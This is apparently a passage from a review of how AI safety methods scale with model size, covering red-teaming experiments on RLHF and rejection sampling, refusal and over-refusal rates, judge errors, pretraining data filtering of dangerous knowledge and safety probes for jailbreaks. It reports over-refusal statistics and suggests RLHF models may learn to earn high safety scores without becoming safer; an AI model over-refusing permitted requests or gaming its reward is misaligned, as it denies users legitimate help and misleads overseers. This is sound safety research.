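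They compared imitation with preference modelling (learning to score the better of two answers higher) on two kinds of task. Preference modelling was more accurate on three tasks where quality varies by degree, such as judging summaries, and its lead tended to grow with model size. The methods differed little on six tasks with only two possible labels, such as whether a program passes its tests. An experimenter who used only one kind of task, even at all seven model sizes, could have reached a conclusion that fails on the other kind.

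Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also affects small and large models differently. Small models lost accuracy on a wide range of language tests. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters gained accuracy when tested without worked examples and kept the same accuracy when given a few. A developer who tried RLHF only on small models would have concluded that it makes models less capable. Bai and colleagues warn in a footnote that safety research confined to small models could mislead in this way.

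Whether a large model loses ability during human-feedback training may depend on the training recipe as well as the model's size. OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model had 175 billion parameters, and its developers still mixed pretraining into the reinforcement learning to prevent such a loss.

Preference models trained mainly to recognize helpful answers did much worse than chance at recognizing harmless ones, and vice versa. Larger models did better at both tasks, and the exact mix of helpfulness and harmlessness training data mattered less for them. A developer who tuned this mix on a small model would overestimate its importance for a large one.

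### Four methods at three sizes

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had people attack four kinds of assistant, each with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters:

- The plain model saw one example of a conversation, just enough to make it answer like an assistant.
- The prompted model imitated the 14 conversations that Askell and colleagues had written.
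- With rejection sampling, the prompted model wrote 16 answers, a preference model of the same size ranked them, and the attacker saw only the two least harmful.
- The RLHF model started as the prompted model and then learned to write answers that the preference model scored highly.

RLHF takes a lot of compute during training but none extra afterwards, whereas rejection sampling takes extra compute at every turn of a conversation. If each token takes two operations per parameter, writing and scoring 16 answers takes about 16 times as much compute as writing the two answers an attacker sees. Assistants with the same number of parameters therefore had different compute budgets.

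The attackers were 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attempts. In each attempt, a worker talked to a randomly chosen assistant without knowing which kind it was. At every turn the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, and at the end rated their own success from 0 to 4. Every combination of method and size received at least 1,151 attempts. The prompted 52-billion-parameter model received 17,739, because the workers' choices in those conversations were used to train the preference models. The crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000.

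Besides collecting the attackers' ratings, Ganguli and colleagues used a preference model to score every answer for harmlessness, and took the lowest score in each conversation as that conversation's result. By this measure, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three kinds of assistant showed no trend. Rejection sampling was the hardest to attack at the smaller sizes, and RLHF matched it at 52 billion parameters. By the attackers' ratings, rejection sampling again did best, but no method showed a clear trend with size.

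The prompt made no discernible difference to the attackers' success. Askell and colleagues had found that the same prompt helped on fixed test questions, and helped large models most. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that fixed questions are less adversarial than a person who adapts to each answer. If so, the benefit that grew with model size was real on the test but was little evidence of how the prompt would hold up against deliberate attacks.

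Testing at a single model size could not have shown that the gap between rejection sampling and RLHF was closing as models grew. A developer who tested only at 2.7 billion parameters would have found that rejection sampling did better, and might have abandoned RLHF. At 52 billion alone, the two methods would have tied on the preference model's score, and the developer might have chosen RLHF because it takes much less compute per answer. Both choices are defensible at the size tested.

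Three model sizes can show the direction of a trend over a 19-fold range, but they can't show whether it continues at larger sizes. The usual formula for a scaling curve has three constants, so it can fit three steadily falling points exactly, leaving no points to test the fit. Above 52 billion parameters, RLHF may overtake rejection sampling, or it may level off at a similar performance, since both methods select answers by the same kind of score.

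The upward trend for RLHF is also less certain than the number of attempts suggests, because RLHF trains the model to maximize the score that shows it. Larger models may have become better at earning high scores without becoming correspondingly harder to attack. The attackers' ratings don't have this problem, but they are subjective. When four people rated the same conversation, their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

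Such noise largely averages out over a thousand attempts. If the attempts were independent, the average rating for each combination would have a standard error of at most 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 4. They weren't fully independent, since about 50 workers made 80% of the attacks, but adjusting for the most prolific and most skilled workers left the main results unchanged. Noise therefore probably doesn't explain the lack of a trend in the ratings.

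The design also scaled the preference model along with the RLHF model, so the trend could come from the size of either. Training a 2.7-billion-parameter model against a 52-billion-parameter preference model would have separated the two effects.

### A prompt that lists possible harms

The failure of the 14 conversations under attack doesn't mean that prompts can't work. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *InvThink*, tested a prompt that makes the model list possible harms, analyse their consequences and set itself constraints before it answers. They compared it with an ordinary safety prompt on 2,652 harmful requests about finance, law and medicine. Three other models judged how harmful the answers were, and Kim and colleagues converted the judgments into a safety score from 0 to 100. They then measured how fast the score rises with the logarithm of model size:

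| Model family | Parameters | Slope with InvThink | Slope with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.27–27B | 9.0 | 4.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 1.5–72B | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6–32B | 4.0 | 4.4 |

InvThink had the highest score at nearly every size in all three families, but its lead over the safety prompt grew clearly only in Gemma-3. In the two Qwen families, the safety prompt had a slightly steeper slope, so its line would eventually cross InvThink's if both trends continued.

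That crossover has no practical meaning. On the Qwen-2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, InvThink scored about 71 and the safety prompt 59. Because the slopes differ by only 1.1, the lines would meet almost 11 units of log size later. With natural logarithms, that is a model about 40,000 times larger, and both lines would pass the maximum score of 100 long before that size. The small differences in slope may also be due to chance, because the reported error bars cover only variation from repeated sampling of the same models.

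When models were asked to reason step by step, without any mention of harm, their safety scores fell beyond 14 billion parameters. Longer reasoning alone therefore doesn't explain InvThink's results at large sizes.

Every request in this test was harmful, so a model that refused everything would have done very well. The slopes can't show whether either prompt also made models refuse more harmless requests. Ganguli and colleagues had the same problem with rejection sampling, which tended to produce harmless answers by being evasive.

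### Why refusal needs two curves

A refusal method can fail by letting a model comply with harmful requests or by making it refuse harmless ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both failures in 21 openly available models and found that the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.032). The Indian model Airavata did badly on both, refusing 40.7% of harmless requests on one benchmark and complying with 11.7% of harmful ones.

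With only 21 models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate relationship remains possible. The correlation was also measured across models from different developers, so stronger refusal training may still reduce one failure and increase the other within a single model.

The same audit covers several families at more than one size. These are the rates on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that look dangerous, together with some harmful ones:

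| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Qwen-2.5, 32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5, 72B | 0.32% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B | 0.13% | 15.69% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Llama-3.3, 70B | 0.26% | 4.36% |

Between the smaller and larger Llama models, over-refusal falls by a factor of 14 while harmful compliance rises ninefold, so which model looks better depends on which rate is plotted. The models come from different releases as well as differing in size, and the judge for these figures was Llama-3.3-70B itself.

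Behaviour differed more between model families than within them. Harmful compliance in DeepSeek-R1 halved between 7 and 32 billion parameters, but the larger DeepSeek model still complied far more often than the smallest Qwen model. Hasan and Biswas attribute the gap between families to differences in safety training, although with so few models per family the gap was not statistically significant.

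Comparing two refusal methods requires measuring both the harmful response rate and the over-refusal rate at every model size. One method is clearly better at a given size if it does better on one rate and no worse on the other. If each method does better on one rate, the experimenter can vary the strength of each, for example by changing the number of safety examples, and compare harmful response rates at equal over-refusal.

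### Refusal training from 2 to 72 billion parameters

A typical refusal in a training set begins with a stock phrase ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and then gives a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated the two parts. They trained models without prior safety training on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals, using only the stock phrase, only the reason, or both. The table shows how often the resulting models refused harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon:

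| Model | Phrase only | Phrase and reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B | 58% | 51% | 31% |
| Gemma-2, 9B | 46% | 52% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 60% | 52% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 58% | 53% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 43% | 51% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 54% | 60% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1, 70B | 60% | 48% | 29% |

The rates are high partly because the judge counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any disclaimer. Training on reasons alone beats the usual format at every size, by 19 to 27 percentage points. The gap grows with size in Qwen2.5, shrinks in Llama-3.1 and stays the same in Gemma-2. Testing any one of these models would have shown which method was better and roughly by how much, which is evidence against the strong form of the claim.

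The order of the two losing formats is much less stable. The phrase alone gives more over-refusal than the full format on the small Qwen2.5 models and less on the largest, and the order changes in the opposite direction in Llama-3.1. The test contains about 550 requests, so the sampling error of a difference is roughly 3 points, and most of these differences are larger. But results can also vary between training runs, and the opposite directions in the two families suggest chance more than an effect of size.

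Kim and Kim also checked the second curve using MaliciousInstruct, a set of harmful requests. Dropping the stock phrase raised compliance from 5% to 10% on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model and from 2% to 7% on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Compliance rose by at most 2 percentage points on the two largest models. The method may therefore reduce safety more on small models, though compliance also rose by 4 points on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model.

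Training on reasons alone remained best throughout, but the ranking of the other two formats changed more consistently with the number of safety examples than with model size. With 256 examples, training on the phrase alone gave less over-refusal than the full format on three of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With 2,048 examples, it gave more on all four. On Llama-3.1, the phrase-only rate rose from 54 to 82%, while the full-format rate rose only from 60 to 66%. A developer who chose between these two formats using 256 examples would usually have picked the one that did worse with 2,048.

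The position of the stock phrase also matters. Moving it from the beginning of the refusal to the end lowered over-refusal on Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters from 60% to 44%. This may help explain the results in *THINK BEFORE REFUSAL*, where Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to reflect on a sensitive request before refusing it. They used 1,800 ordinary examples and 200 harmful requests, for which GPT-4 wrote the reflections. They compared this with training on ordinary refusals to the same requests, across 15 models with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

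Si and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more because they reason better. These are the over-refusal rates for three of the seven families on XSTest, a set of harmless requests with alarming words:

| Model | Ordinary refusals | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7B | 26% | 8% |
| Llama-2, 13B | 20% | 3% |
| Llama-2, 70B | 36% | 4% |
| Llama-3, 8B | 21% | 8% |
| Llama-3, 70B | 28% | 12% |
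| Llama-3.1, 8B | 22% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1, 70B | 33% | 14% |

The gap in percentage points is wider at the largest size than at the smallest in six of the seven families. Much of the widening comes from the baseline, which refuses more harmless requests as the models grow. Even with reflection, the over-refusal rate is higher at the largest size than at the smallest in five families, including Llama-3 and Llama-3.1.

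Reflection divided the odds of a false refusal by about 3 at both sizes of Llama-3 and Llama-3.1. In these two families, the method works about equally well at both sizes, and it removes more false refusals from the larger model because that model has more to begin with. In Llama-2, reflection divided the odds by 4 at 7 billion parameters and by 13.5 at 70 billion, so the benefit does seem to grow with size in that family.

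The trend in the baseline is even clearer on the harder requests in OR-Bench. In all seven families, the largest model over-refuses more than the smallest, with or without reflection. One plausible reason is that every model saw the same 200 harmful requests, and larger models learn more from a few examples, so they may have learned to refuse more thoroughly but also too broadly. The Gemma-2 results fit this explanation. Under ordinary refusal training, compliance with harmful XSTest requests fell from 17% at 2 billion parameters to 4% at 9 billion, while over-refusal on OR-Bench rose from 29% to 36%.

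If this is right, the best number of safety examples depends on model size. Giving every model the same number would put large models at a disadvantage on over-refusal, much as a fixed learning rate can put one method at a disadvantage at some sizes.

### How a judge can distort the curve

All these rates depend on a judge, and judges agree much more on refusals than on harm. Hasan and Biswas had two models from different developers judge the same answers. Across the audited models, the two judges' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.990, but their harmful compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.356. On one benchmark, the same Llama model had a harmful compliance rate of 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. A check by hand didn't settle which judge was right. The annotator reportedly agreed with one judge in 47 of 50 disputed cases and with the other in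 41, which is impossible if the judges disagreed in all 50.

A judge that is always too strict shifts a whole curve up or down, but one whose errors depend on model size can create a trend where none exists. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found signs of this in four chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models further on harmless data, gave them 1,840 unsafe requests, and used one judge to decide whether an answer was harmful and another to decide whether the model had complied.

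The harmfulness and compliance scores can differ, because a model can respond to a dangerous request with a safe explanation. But they should usually rise and fall together, and after training on general instructions they did so more closely in the larger models. In the smallest model, they often moved in opposite directions. Its harmfulness score fell between the first and fifth pass through the data while its compliance score rose overall, so whether further training made this model safer depends on which judge is used.

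Vishnubhotla and colleagues suspect that small models give less coherent answers, which lead the judges to make mistakes. They observed such mistakes with a 4-billion-parameter model that they had trained on multiple-choice science questions. The model answered even harmful requests with single letters, and the judge marked many of these letters as unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone do harm.

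Errors of this kind can make a method's benefit appear to shrink with size. SafeLoRA is a correction that keeps further training from undoing a model's safety training. The table compares harmful response rates with and without it, using the most accurate version of each model:

| Training data | Model | Without SafeLoRA | With SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice science | Qwen3, 4B | 48.7% | 5.8% |
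| Multiple-choice science | Qwen3, 8B | 35.8% | 18.6% |
| School mathematics | Qwen3, 4B | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| School mathematics | Qwen3, 8B | 7.0% | 5.9% |

After training on multiple-choice questions, SafeLoRA's advantage falls from 43 points at 4 billion parameters to 17 at 8 billion. After training on mathematics, where the models write out full solutions, the advantage is between 1 and 2 points at both sizes. SafeLoRA also kept answers more coherent after the multiple-choice training, so some of its large advantage there probably comes from the judge mis-scoring single-letter answers.

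A simple formula shows how this works. Let q be the share of incoherent answers, f the share of those that the judge wrongly calls harmful, and h the true harmful rate among coherent answers. The measured rate is then

(1 − q)h + qf.

Suppose that 5% of coherent answers and 50% of incoherent answers are counted as harmful at every model size. If 40% of a small model's answers are incoherent and none of a large model's are, the measured rate of harmful answers falls from 23% for the small model to 5% for the large one, and the large model looks much safer.

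The measured gap between two methods can change for the same reason. If both methods produce the same share of incoherent answers, the terms qf cancel and the measured gap is (1 − q) times the true one. A constant true gap of 20 points would appear as 12 points in the small model and 20 in the large one. If one method makes answers less coherent than the other does, the errors no longer cancel, and the judge may even rank the methods wrongly. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend measuring coherence alongside safety, for instance by how well another language model predicts the text. For a scaling curve, experimenters would need to do this for both methods at every size.

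## Data filtering and probes: when a method gains from scale

Removing a subject from a model's training text handicaps a large model more than a small one, so a developer who tests such a filter only on small models will underestimate its effect. Filters that select text for general quality, by contrast, help most when compute is limited, and at large budgets they may do more harm than good.

A safety filter deletes text about a dangerous subject before pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, so that the model never learns the subject. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, where a jailbreak or further training can bring it out.

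### Filtering medicine out of the training text

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how the effect of such a filter changes with scale. They could not afford to train models large enough to show measurable skill at, say, designing biological weapons, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving closely related subjects such as biology. Even for medicine, they needed to train on educational web pages, because 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on ordinary web text did poorly on medical tests.

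The experiment had five steps:

1. They labelled the tokens in a sample of documents as medical or non-medical. For this they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can often interpret. About 600 features of Google's Gemma 2 9B responded to medical content. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated one and stood next to a medical token.
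2. They trained a classifier with 224 million parameters on these labels and ran it over the whole training text.
3. They filtered the medical tokens in one of two ways. With masking, the model still reads these tokens but never learns to predict them. With removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it. A third filter dropped whole documents that a similar classifier judged to be medical.
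4. They trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on each filtered version and on the unfiltered text. Parameters and data grew in the proportion that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend.
5. They measured each model's loss on medical papers, biology papers and papers about other subjects.

Token filtering removes less harmless text than document filtering. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter also misses many medical passages, because about 77% of all documents contained some medical tokens. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering hurt performance on biology less than document filtering did for the same drop in performance on medicine.

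### How to calculate the slowdown

A successful filter keeps the loss on medical text high. Rathi and Radford converted this loss into compute, much as Held and colleagues had done for gaps between kinds of text. They plotted the medical loss of the unfiltered models against training compute on logarithmic axes and joined the points with straight lines. They then read off the compute C_b at which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss as a filtered model trained with compute C_f. The slowdown, C_f/C_b, is a compute multiplier, except that here the developer wants learning to be inefficient.

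Suppose the medical loss falls as aC^(−α) without the filter and as a′C^(−α′) with it. Setting the two losses equal gives

C_f/C_b = (a′/a)^(1/α) · C_f^(1 − α′/α).

Filtering made the exponent on medical text smaller, so α′ is less than α and the slowdown grows with compute.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000 for token removal and about 30 for document filtering. In this series, compute grows roughly with the square of model size. The largest model with token removal therefore predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 22 million parameters, and the largest model with document filtering did about as well as an ordinary model with 330 million. Both slowdowns grew with model size, and token removal had the larger slowdown at every size. Testing only the smallest models would have ranked the two filters correctly but greatly understated how much each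 slows a larger model.

The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the figure of 30. The largest model in the series took only about 890 times as much compute as the smallest, so estimating a 7,000-fold reduction from the largest seems to require extending the unfiltered baseline curve down to about an eighth of the smallest model's compute.

Loss may also overstate the model's lack of medical knowledge. A model that is never trained to predict medical words may give them low probabilities however much medical knowledge it has. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this biases loss in favour of masking, and they also tested their largest models on multiple-choice questions. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They matched the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology and medicine, and token filtering slightly lowered their scores on biology. When the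 models wrote free-form answers to consumers' medical questions, token filtering reduced correctness by a factor of 10 to 20.

These question benchmarks did not show an effect of filtering on the smaller models, because even the unfiltered ones were too weak for filtering to make them visibly worse. A developer who tested only small models on exam questions would have concluded that filtering does nothing. The evidence that the effect grows with scale therefore comes from loss, while the exam results confirm a large effect at only one model size.

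Rathi and Radford also measured how well filtering resists an attacker at different model sizes. They trained the medical knowledge back into their models and compared filtering with RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many. In larger models, restoring the knowledge took a smaller share of pretraining compute under every method, but the share fell most steeply for RMU, so filtering's advantage over RMU grew with size.

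### Results from a single model size

Some of the best-known evidence for safety filtering comes from one model size. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed the 8.4% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The models trained on the filtered data kept their unrelated abilities. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

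Each of these models took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train by the 6ND formula, nearly 60 times the compute of Rathi and Radford's largest model if theirs saw 20 tokens per parameter. O'Brien and colleagues trained only until the unfiltered model answered half the questions correctly on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats, and used the rest of their compute for filtering experiments. They had good reason not to use a much smaller model, because a weak model's score on that test is a poor measure of its knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and they had to remove questions that models could guess from the answers alone.

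The result is strong evidence that filtering works at 6.9 billion parameters, but it doesn't show whether the protection would be stronger or weaker at 70 billion. Combining it with smaller studies doesn't produce a scaling curve either. The other open studies of safety filtering that O'Brien and colleagues cite used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and several of them filtered toxic language instead of dangerous knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists how data curation scales with data and model size as an open question.

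Filtering also seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The growing effect on medicine is therefore weak evidence about filters for narrower behaviours such as deception.

### Quality filters loosen as compute grows

Developers also filter web text to improve a model's general ability, and the best filter for this purpose becomes less strict with scale. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) introduces a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and keeps the highest-ranked ones. The experimenters trained over 500 models to compare this method with other ways of selecting text. Keeping the top 3% of the data worked best at 10²⁰ operations, and keeping the top 30% worked best at 10²³. The models behind the fitted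 curves used at most 6 × 10²¹ operations, so the 30% figure is probably an extrapolation.

If the trend holds, a developer who chose the threshold at the small budget and reused it at the large one would train on only a tenth of the text worth keeping. The filter remained useful over the range tested, since training without it took on average 4.7 times as much compute to reach the same benchmark scores.

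In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that with enough compute and a limited supply of text, it is best not to filter the text at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and applied five common filters, which kept between 2 and 50% of it. They then trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text many times, and compared the lowest loss each version could reach regardless of compute.

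At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered text did worse than those trained on at least four of the five filtered versions, and showed no sign of catching up even after 100 billion tokens. From 330 million parameters upward, models trained on the unfiltered text beat all five after enough training, and the crossover came earlier in larger models. The ranking thus depended on both model size and training length, and a study of only the smallest model would have missed the reversal.

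Part of the result comes from how little text filtering leaves. RefinedWeb, one of the stricter filters, kept 13% of the sample, or about 87 million tokens. A model that trains on them for billions of tokens sees the same text many times, while the unfiltered sample contains nearly eight times as much distinct text. When Mohri and colleagues started from larger samples, the crossover came later. To beat RefinedWeb, a model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through the unfiltered text when the sample had 670 million tokens, three passes when it had 2 billion, and ten when it had 10 billion.

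For a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, they project a crossover near 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest existing training runs. The exact figure is very uncertain because the projection covers one filter and extrapolates to a collection 24,000 times larger than any they tested. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck.

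### Why the two kinds of filtering scale in opposite directions

Larger models learn more from whatever text they see. A quality filter discards pages that contain some useful information mixed with much that is useless, and a small model has too little capacity to absorb the one without losing ground to the other. Mohri and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that has to serve several unrelated tasks at once. If the model has rank r, meaning that it can represent r independent patterns, its lowest possible error is

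σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … + noise,

where σ_j measures the importance of the j-th pattern in the data. When r is small, patterns from poor text compete with useful ones for space. Once r covers them all, only the noise remains, and the poor text no longer does any damage.

Their experiments with deliberately bad text are consistent with this. They added documents with their words shuffled, up to eight times the volume of the original sample. The additions made the 15-million-parameter model worse. But with 330 million parameters and long training, all but the largest addition lowered the loss, presumably because even shuffled documents show which words occur together.

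A developer uses a safety filter to make the model learn less about the removed subject. If that subject is medicine, an unfiltered model learns more of it as it grows, while a filtered model has little medical text to learn from, so the gap between them widens. The ability to learn from everything, which makes quality filters less useful, therefore makes safety filters more useful.

That ability could eventually weaken safety filters. A model that can learn from scrambled documents may also learn medicine from the few passages that a classifier misses. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility and call for tests beyond 7 billion parameters. Adding random errors to the classifier's labels sharply reduced the slowdown, even at low error rates. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training, which suggests that early exposure is hard to undo later.

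A stricter threshold catches more of the missed passages but deletes more harmless text. In models of up to 521 million parameters, stricter filters raised the loss on other subjects, but larger models came closer to doing poorly on medicine while doing well on everything else. Rathi and Radford argue that a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from the text that remains. A developer with more compute may therefore have reason to loosen the filter for quality and to tighten it for safety.

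Users can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, whatever the filtering threshold. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt included the relevant passage. The models tested were all one size, and larger models may use such passages even better.

### Probes that read a model's activations

A safety probe is a small classifier that flags harmful content using a language model's activations, the numbers the model calculates internally as it processes a text. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tested how well probes work as the monitored model grows. They varied the model's size (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), its family (20 models across five families), the number of labelled examples (32 to a million), the task and the type of probe. The six tasks include recognizing false statements, harmful requests and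 jailbreaks.

They measured a probe's error E as the chance that it gives a harmless example a higher score than a harmful one, so random guessing has an error of 0.5. With N for the model's parameters in billions and D for the number of labels, they fitted

E(N, D) = F + (0.5 − F) · B/(B + D√N), where F = A·N^(−α).

F is the floor that the error approaches with unlimited labels, and it falls with model size as a power law. The second term is the error's remaining distance from that floor. It is 0.5 − F with no labels and shrinks as labels are added, faster in larger models because of the factor √N. For recognizing false statements in the Qwen2.5 family, A is 0.15, α is 0.22 and B is about 3,400. With 10,000 labels, the formula gives the 7-billion-parameter model an error of 0.14, of which 0.095 is the floor.

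With a million labels, the measured error on this task fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest. The number of labels needed for an error of 0.20 fell far more:

| Model size | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5B | 310,000 |
| 1.5B | 11,000 |
| 3B | 3,100 |
| 7B | 6,200 |
| 14B | 2,100 |
| 32B | 4,700 |
| 72B | 480 |

Someone who tried probes only on the smallest model might well give up on them. But the larger model needs about twice as many labels at two steps in the table, from 3 to 7 billion parameters and from 14 to 32 billion, so comparing either pair alone would suggest that probes get worse with scale.

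Which of two types of probe performs better depends mainly on the number of labels. The simpler probe reads one layer of the model at the last token, and the more complex one reads every layer at every token. On the false-statement task with 32 labels, the simple probe led at all seven Qwen2.5 sizes. With a million labels, the complex probe led by 0.08 on the smallest model but by less than 0.005 on the two largest, so testing only on a small model would overstate its benefit on larger ones.

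With 10,000 labels, the ranking of the probes does change with model size. The simple probe led on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the complex one led from 14 billion upward. On the 32-billion-parameter model, however, the two curves cross at about 9,100 labels, so the probes are almost tied at 10,000. The formulas had predicted that crossing at 9,300 labels when fitted only to models of up to 14 billion parameters.

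Across all tasks and the model families with enough sizes, choosing by the formulas gave the better probe for a larger model, or one within 0.005 of it, in 82% of cases. Always choosing the complex probe did so in 61%. Wrong choices based on the formulas added only 0.006 to the error on average. In this case, a researcher who has curves for both probes over several model sizes and label counts can plan for a crossover instead of being misled by it.

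Two model sizes are not enough to fit such a curve. On the false-statement task, Wu and Wei's estimates of the exponent α for the complex probe ranged from −0.08 to 0.57 when fitted to pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models, compared with 0.22 when fitted to all seven. Every run of three or more neighbouring sizes gave a positive exponent, and the estimates settled once the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest. The slope also differs between model families. Doubling the model's size cuts the error by 24% in Qwen3.5 but by 7% in Ministral-3, so a curve fitted to one family does not reliably predict the error in another.

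## How well small experiments predict the ranking at larger scale

Small experiments often correctly predict which of two options will do better at larger scale. In one of the largest tests, comparisons at 150 million parameters predicted the better option at 1 billion in about 80% of cases. This is the best evidence so far against the strong claim that rankings from a single model size are generally untrustworthy.

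*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 pretraining datasets by training 1,050 language models, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination of dataset and size. Some datasets come from different sources, while others are the same text with different filtering or mixing. Each model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter and scored by its average accuracy on ten sets of multiple-choice questions.

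Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of options for which a small experiment picks the one that wins at the target scale. Let P be the set of pairs, y an option's score at the target scale and ŷ the score predicted from small experiments. Then

decision accuracy = (1/|P|) · Σ 1[sign(ŷ_A − ŷ_B) = sign(y_A − y_B)].

The sum runs over all pairs (A, B), and each pair counts 1 if the two signs agree and 0 if they don't. Twenty-five datasets form 300 pairs, so 80% accuracy means about 240 correct choices, compared with 150 on average from guessing. The 150-million-parameter runs used about 2% of the compute of the target runs.

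Magnusson and colleagues also tested whether fitting scaling curves improves these predictions. For each dataset, they fitted loss as a power law in compute with an asymptote, then accuracy as an S-shaped function of loss. They chose the dataset with the higher predicted accuracy at 1 billion parameters. None of eight variants of this method beat ranking the datasets at one size with the same compute.

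Using the ranking at one size to predict the ranking at a larger size assumes that the order never changes, so it can't predict a crossover. Without noise, the decision accuracy would equal the share of pairs that keep their order between 150 million and 1 billion parameters, so 80% would mean that a fifth of the pairs change places. But noise also causes mistakes. Suppose that a fraction c of pairs really change places and that noise independently reverses the measured order of a fraction e. The small experiment then gives the wrong order for c + e − 2ce of the pairs. An error rate of 20% therefore implies that 12.5% of pairs cross if e is 10%, and that no pairs cross if e is 20%.

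We don't know how many of the wrong choices come from real crossings between scaling curves and how many come from noise. Magnusson and colleagues infer from the high accuracy of small-scale predictions that relatively few crossovers occur, but they also observe that the measured curves cross frequently, and they find it hard to tell real crossings from noise. For some datasets, the standard deviation between seeds at 1 billion parameters was up to 2 points of accuracy on most tasks. The curves that cross most easily belong to pairs that perform most similarly, so many of the wrong choices probably did little harm.

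The target models in this test were only about seven times larger than the small ones, and the datasets had not been selected for doing well at small scale. A researcher who tries ten modifications on one model and publishes the best is selecting partly for luck and partly for advantages specific to that model size. Modifications published this way therefore probably lose their lead at larger scale more often than the datasets in this test did.

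### When a curve predicts better than a single size

Fitting a curve can make a forecast worse even when the gap between two methods changes with model size. Suppose a researcher measures the gap at four model sizes, each double the last, and wants to predict it at four times the largest size. Each measurement has noise with standard deviation σ. If the researcher uses the measured gap at the largest size as the forecast, the mean squared error is σ² + Δ², where Δ is the true change in the gap between that size and the target size.

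If the gap changes linearly with the logarithm of size, extending a straight line through all four points removes the Δ² term from the mean squared error, but noise at each point tilts the line and leaves an error of 2.7σ². The line therefore predicts better only if Δ exceeds about 1.3σ. This may explain why curves didn't help in *DataDecide* but did help Wu and Wei choose between safety probes, where the gap changed a lot with model size.

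Less noise improves either kind of forecast. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) divided the spread of different models' scores on a benchmark by the variation in one model's score over its last few training checkpoints. Across benchmarks, this ratio correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79, although neither the spread nor the variation predicted it well alone. Averaging a model's results over several checkpoints consistently improved predictions.

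How well small models predict the ranking depends heavily on the outcome measured. In *DataDecide*, very small models could predict the ranking on ARC Easy, which consists of school science questions, with about 100,000 times less compute than the target runs. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, no smaller model predicted the ranking much better than chance. For two programming benchmarks, decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80% when Magnusson and colleagues ranked the small models by the probability they gave to the correct answer instead of by the share of problems they solved.

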